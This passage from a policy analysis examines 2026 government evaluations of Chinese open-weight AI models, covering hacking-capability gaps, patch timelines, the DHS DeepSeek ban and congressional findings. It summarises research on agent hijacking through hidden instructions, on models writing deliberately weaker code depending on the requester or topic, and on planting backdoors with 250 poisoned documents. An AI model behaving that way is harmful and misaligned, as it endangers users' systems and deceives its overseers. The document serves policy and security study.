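UK AISI concluded from its estimate that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before current hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. It pointed to National Cyber Security Centre advice that organisations invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. That advice came before the estimate, so it is not evidence that the measured gap changed anyone's guidance.

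AISI did not compare the gap with the time that organisations take to install security fixes. Verizon's 2024 annual study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within five days.

If organisations kept repairing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, the share still open would fall like this:

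| Time since the fix became available | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 68% |
| 4 months | 22% |
| 7 months | 7% |
| 9 months | 3% |

The true figures for later months are probably worse, because the flaws that remain tend to be on old or neglected systems. Even so, four to seven months is enough to repair most flaws that already have a fix. A nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware considers possible if Chinese developers fall further behind, would leave even fewer flaws unrepaired.

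Defenders had less time than the headline figure, because Mythos Preview had already been out for about three months when AISI published its estimate. That left one to four months before an open-weight model could be expected to match it. By the calculation above, a fix issued on the day of publication would still be missing from about two-thirds of affected systems a month later.

The 55 days also leave out some of the time needed to defend against the kind of hacking that worries AISI. The new closed models can find flaws that nobody has reported. Before customers can start installing a fix, a defender has to find the flaw and the software's maker has to write the fix. All of this has to happen within the gap.

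Defenders also need access to the better model to find a flaw first. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic strictly limited the release of Mythos Preview after warning in April about the model's ability to find flaws. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, defenders lost access along with everyone else. For an organisation that can't use the leading closed models, preparation time is mostly a chance to do ordinary security work faster.

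Few organisations have said publicly that they changed anything in response. The clearest account comes from DoorDash, an American delivery company that runs several families of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal altered files) and uses several overlapping guardrails. These precautions make sense against hijacking or tampering, and CAISI had measured hijacking in DeepSeek's models. But Uren does not connect them to any test, and they would not protect DoorDash from a criminal who uses K3 to attack it from outside.

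Officials have reacted more visibly to closed models than to open-weight ones. In May, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos finding software flaws. The committee said the demonstration reinforced the urgency of getting advanced American models to the government's civilian cyber defenders. The Straits Times reports that the White House sped up its work on AI safety after Anthropic's warning in April. In both cases the developer supplied the evidence, months before the institutes measured how close open-weight models had come.

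### How American officials have used CAISI's results

On the day CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The think tanks CNAS and the Manhattan Institute have since argued for policy using the evaluation's finding that agents running on DeepSeek's model were much easier to hijack than those running on American models.

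On 24 July 2026, ten months after that evaluation, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. This was the government's firmest action against a Chinese developer. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department made the order public only on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter 26 June, but the other accounts agree on July.

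DHS's main concern was where users' data goes. DeepSeek stores the data in China and collects personal information when users sign up, and Chinese law gives the state broad access to company systems. The department also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and said the models might contain malware or other flaws, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). None of these accounts mentions CAISI's hijacking result, which seems more relevant to an agency than vulnerabilities in a phone app.

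The difference matters because the order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. A downloaded copy of V4 Pro on an American server sends no prompts to China, so the department's main reason doesn't apply to it. CAISI's result might apply, because the downloaded copy has the same weights that follow hidden instructions so readily. DHS could have used the test to justify the part of the order that its other evidence supports least.

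Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order. Suppliers whose software contained DeepSeek's models may therefore have had no chance to provide test results to support a request. DHS will review the order every year, so later tests could still affect it.

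### The testing programme that leaves out open weights

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had not released the testing framework called for in June's Executive Order 14409, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Reports of the exemption for Chinese open-weight models therefore rely on unnamed sources. NDTV Profit reported in *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* that spokespeople for the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no immediate comment.

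Hess (2026) noted the next day, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt as well. Xinhua reports that the programme asks developers to submit only closed American models with "state of the art" hacking ability. It adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that companies and the White House may disagree about what that phrase means.

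The exemption for Chinese models probably changes little. The programme is voluntary and takes place before release, so Moonshot or DeepSeek would have few reasons to take part, and CAISI can download their models afterwards. The exemption for American models matters more, because officials could realistically persuade OpenAI or Meta to submit an open-weight model before publication, when the company could still withhold the weights if the results were bad.

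The decision went against Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, says that almost the entire American technology industry opposed such restrictions. It also describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, in which companies would have a large say in safety reviews. It was not clear whether the proposal would become part of the executive order or a separate bill.

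Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect the gap estimates because UK AISI needs access to American closed models to measure the leading end of the gap. If it had to wait until those models were on sale, its estimates would reach defenders later.

### What the House committees asked of testing

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and published their findings on 20 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the two chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from the companies.

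One of the five findings by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part of their case "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect, wherever its developer is based.

The evidence for the finding is stronger than Uren acknowledges. The Manhattan Institute describes two experiments on models that were already public. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the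 US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%.

A standard coding benchmark would miss this because it doesn't vary who is asking or mention Tibet. The experiments show that testers can find the problem with a better-designed test, after release and without the developer's help. They do not show why the models behave this way. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

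On testing, the committees mainly asked for shared evaluation infrastructure as part of a national programme to produce American open-weight models. The programme would also offer public computing power and legal access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Uren reports that government purchasing would provide steady demand for the resulting models. Testing of this kind would mainly help American developers build a competitor.

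The committees proposed restricting Chinese models based on their origin. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to ban these models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. By the earlier cost calculation, CAISI tests would have no value for this decision, because the government would exclude a Chinese model even if it passed every test.

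If testers can't find a well-hidden backdoor, passing the tests proves little, which could justify banning models by country of origin. But the same reasoning gives grounds to doubt American models. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and an attacker could slip that many into any developer's training data. A ban by origin guards against a Chinese company planting a backdoor under state pressure, but not against other attackers.

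The chairmen's report opens with an early warning that officials failed to act on. In 2012 the House intelligence committee called equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The chairmen expect the same to happen with Chinese AI models. Their example suggests that a good forecast achieves little when its recipients have no affordable alternative.

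Uren reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all said they choose models by performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. He adds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. An institute's findings about a model's safeguards can influence that choice only if a security failure would harm the customer, as it might harm Airbnb if someone hijacked the Alibaba models in its customer support.

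### Making publication depend on a test

Leading American developers are already asking Congress for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security threats. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed granting it in exchange for scheduled open-weight releases. The proposal would give independent evaluators influence before those developers publish. The institute concedes that the models would need to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose the developer's intellectual property. It thinks some models could meet all three conditions, but perhaps only a narrow range.

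Tests of Chinese models that are already public could help locate that range. In the joint assessment, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and the leading American models averaged 76%. An evaluator might approve an American model that scored about as well as K3, since it would add little to what criminals can already download. It might hold back one that scored 60%. The evaluator would also have to check how the model performed after further training, and guard against a baseline that rises with every Chinese release. The scheme would bind only the companies that accepted the antitrust protection, so Moonshot and DeepSeek could publish as before.

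The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish weights under a free licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights at a time, according to Digital Trends. On the usual estimate of six calculations per active weight for each training token, it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size.

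The European Commission can also evaluate a model that is already on the market and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. A recall could stop Moonshot from offering the files in Europe, but it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. An evaluation would therefore have the most influence on hosting companies and the developer's next release.

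American industry has argued against restrictions of this kind. The letter of 24 July appeared the day after the K3 assessment with 25 signatories. That number doubled within a day as OpenAI, Google and others joined, Digital Trends reports, and it later passed 70. The signatories said that open weights support innovation and cybersecurity research and let organisations run AI on private infrastructure. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December and emphasised lower costs across many industries.

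These are arguments against broad bans, and a company could sign the letter and still welcome tests, because publishing results after release restricts nobody. K3's size also gives the signatories some support. Its compressed weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with many processors, and Digital Trends expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it widely. Hosts can monitor customers and refuse service, so the government could ask them to act on a test result without restricting the weights. CNAS made a similar proposal in June, asking the Commerce Department to write security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.

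### Whether the tests serve competition more than warning

Critics can reasonably ask whether American tests of Chinese models are mainly meant to show which country is ahead. Lutnick used the first one to advertise American AI. The House Select Committee on China released its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline that China wants to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Shen treated the K3 assessment, a hacking test, as news about who is ahead by presenting it as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI.

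The size of the gap also matters in the argument over slowing AI development. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She concludes that fear of losing a race shapes decisions more than benchmarks do, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. If she is right, even an accurate measurement of the gap may change little, because people who want a larger lead will want one whatever the result is.

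The institutes can reply that a measurement is useful whatever the motive behind it. A small firm with a weak network needs to know that K3 completed a 32-step attack, whether or not officials ran the test to reassure investors. The institutes have also published results unfavorable to the United States. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, and CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The Manhattan Institute reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. This suggests that the DeepSeek models were vulnerable to hijacking because of how they were trained rather than because their weights were published.

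A report that compares countries' models should emphasize different results from one that warns of danger, even when the data are the same. The joint assessment opens with how far K3 trails the leading American models, and reports only near the end that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own. Someone who read only the opening would learn that K3 is not the best hacking model, but little about whether it is good enough to cause harm.

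CNAS, which wants a tougher line on China, makes the same criticism. It argues for measuring what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because relative rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. For example, the institutes might warn that a model can complete an attack that takes a human expert 20 hours, and report how often it succeeds. They already collect both figures, so they could put them first without more testing.

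The choice of models is harder to defend. All the CAISI assessments in the table of delays are of Chinese models, with gpt-oss included only for comparison. This is because CAISI has a mandate to assess foreign models, and the leading open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese. But criminals can download American models just as easily. If CAISI ran the same hacking and hijacking tests on Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December, and published the results as quickly as it did for V4 Pro, defenders would have a fuller warning and critics would have less reason to suspect its motives.
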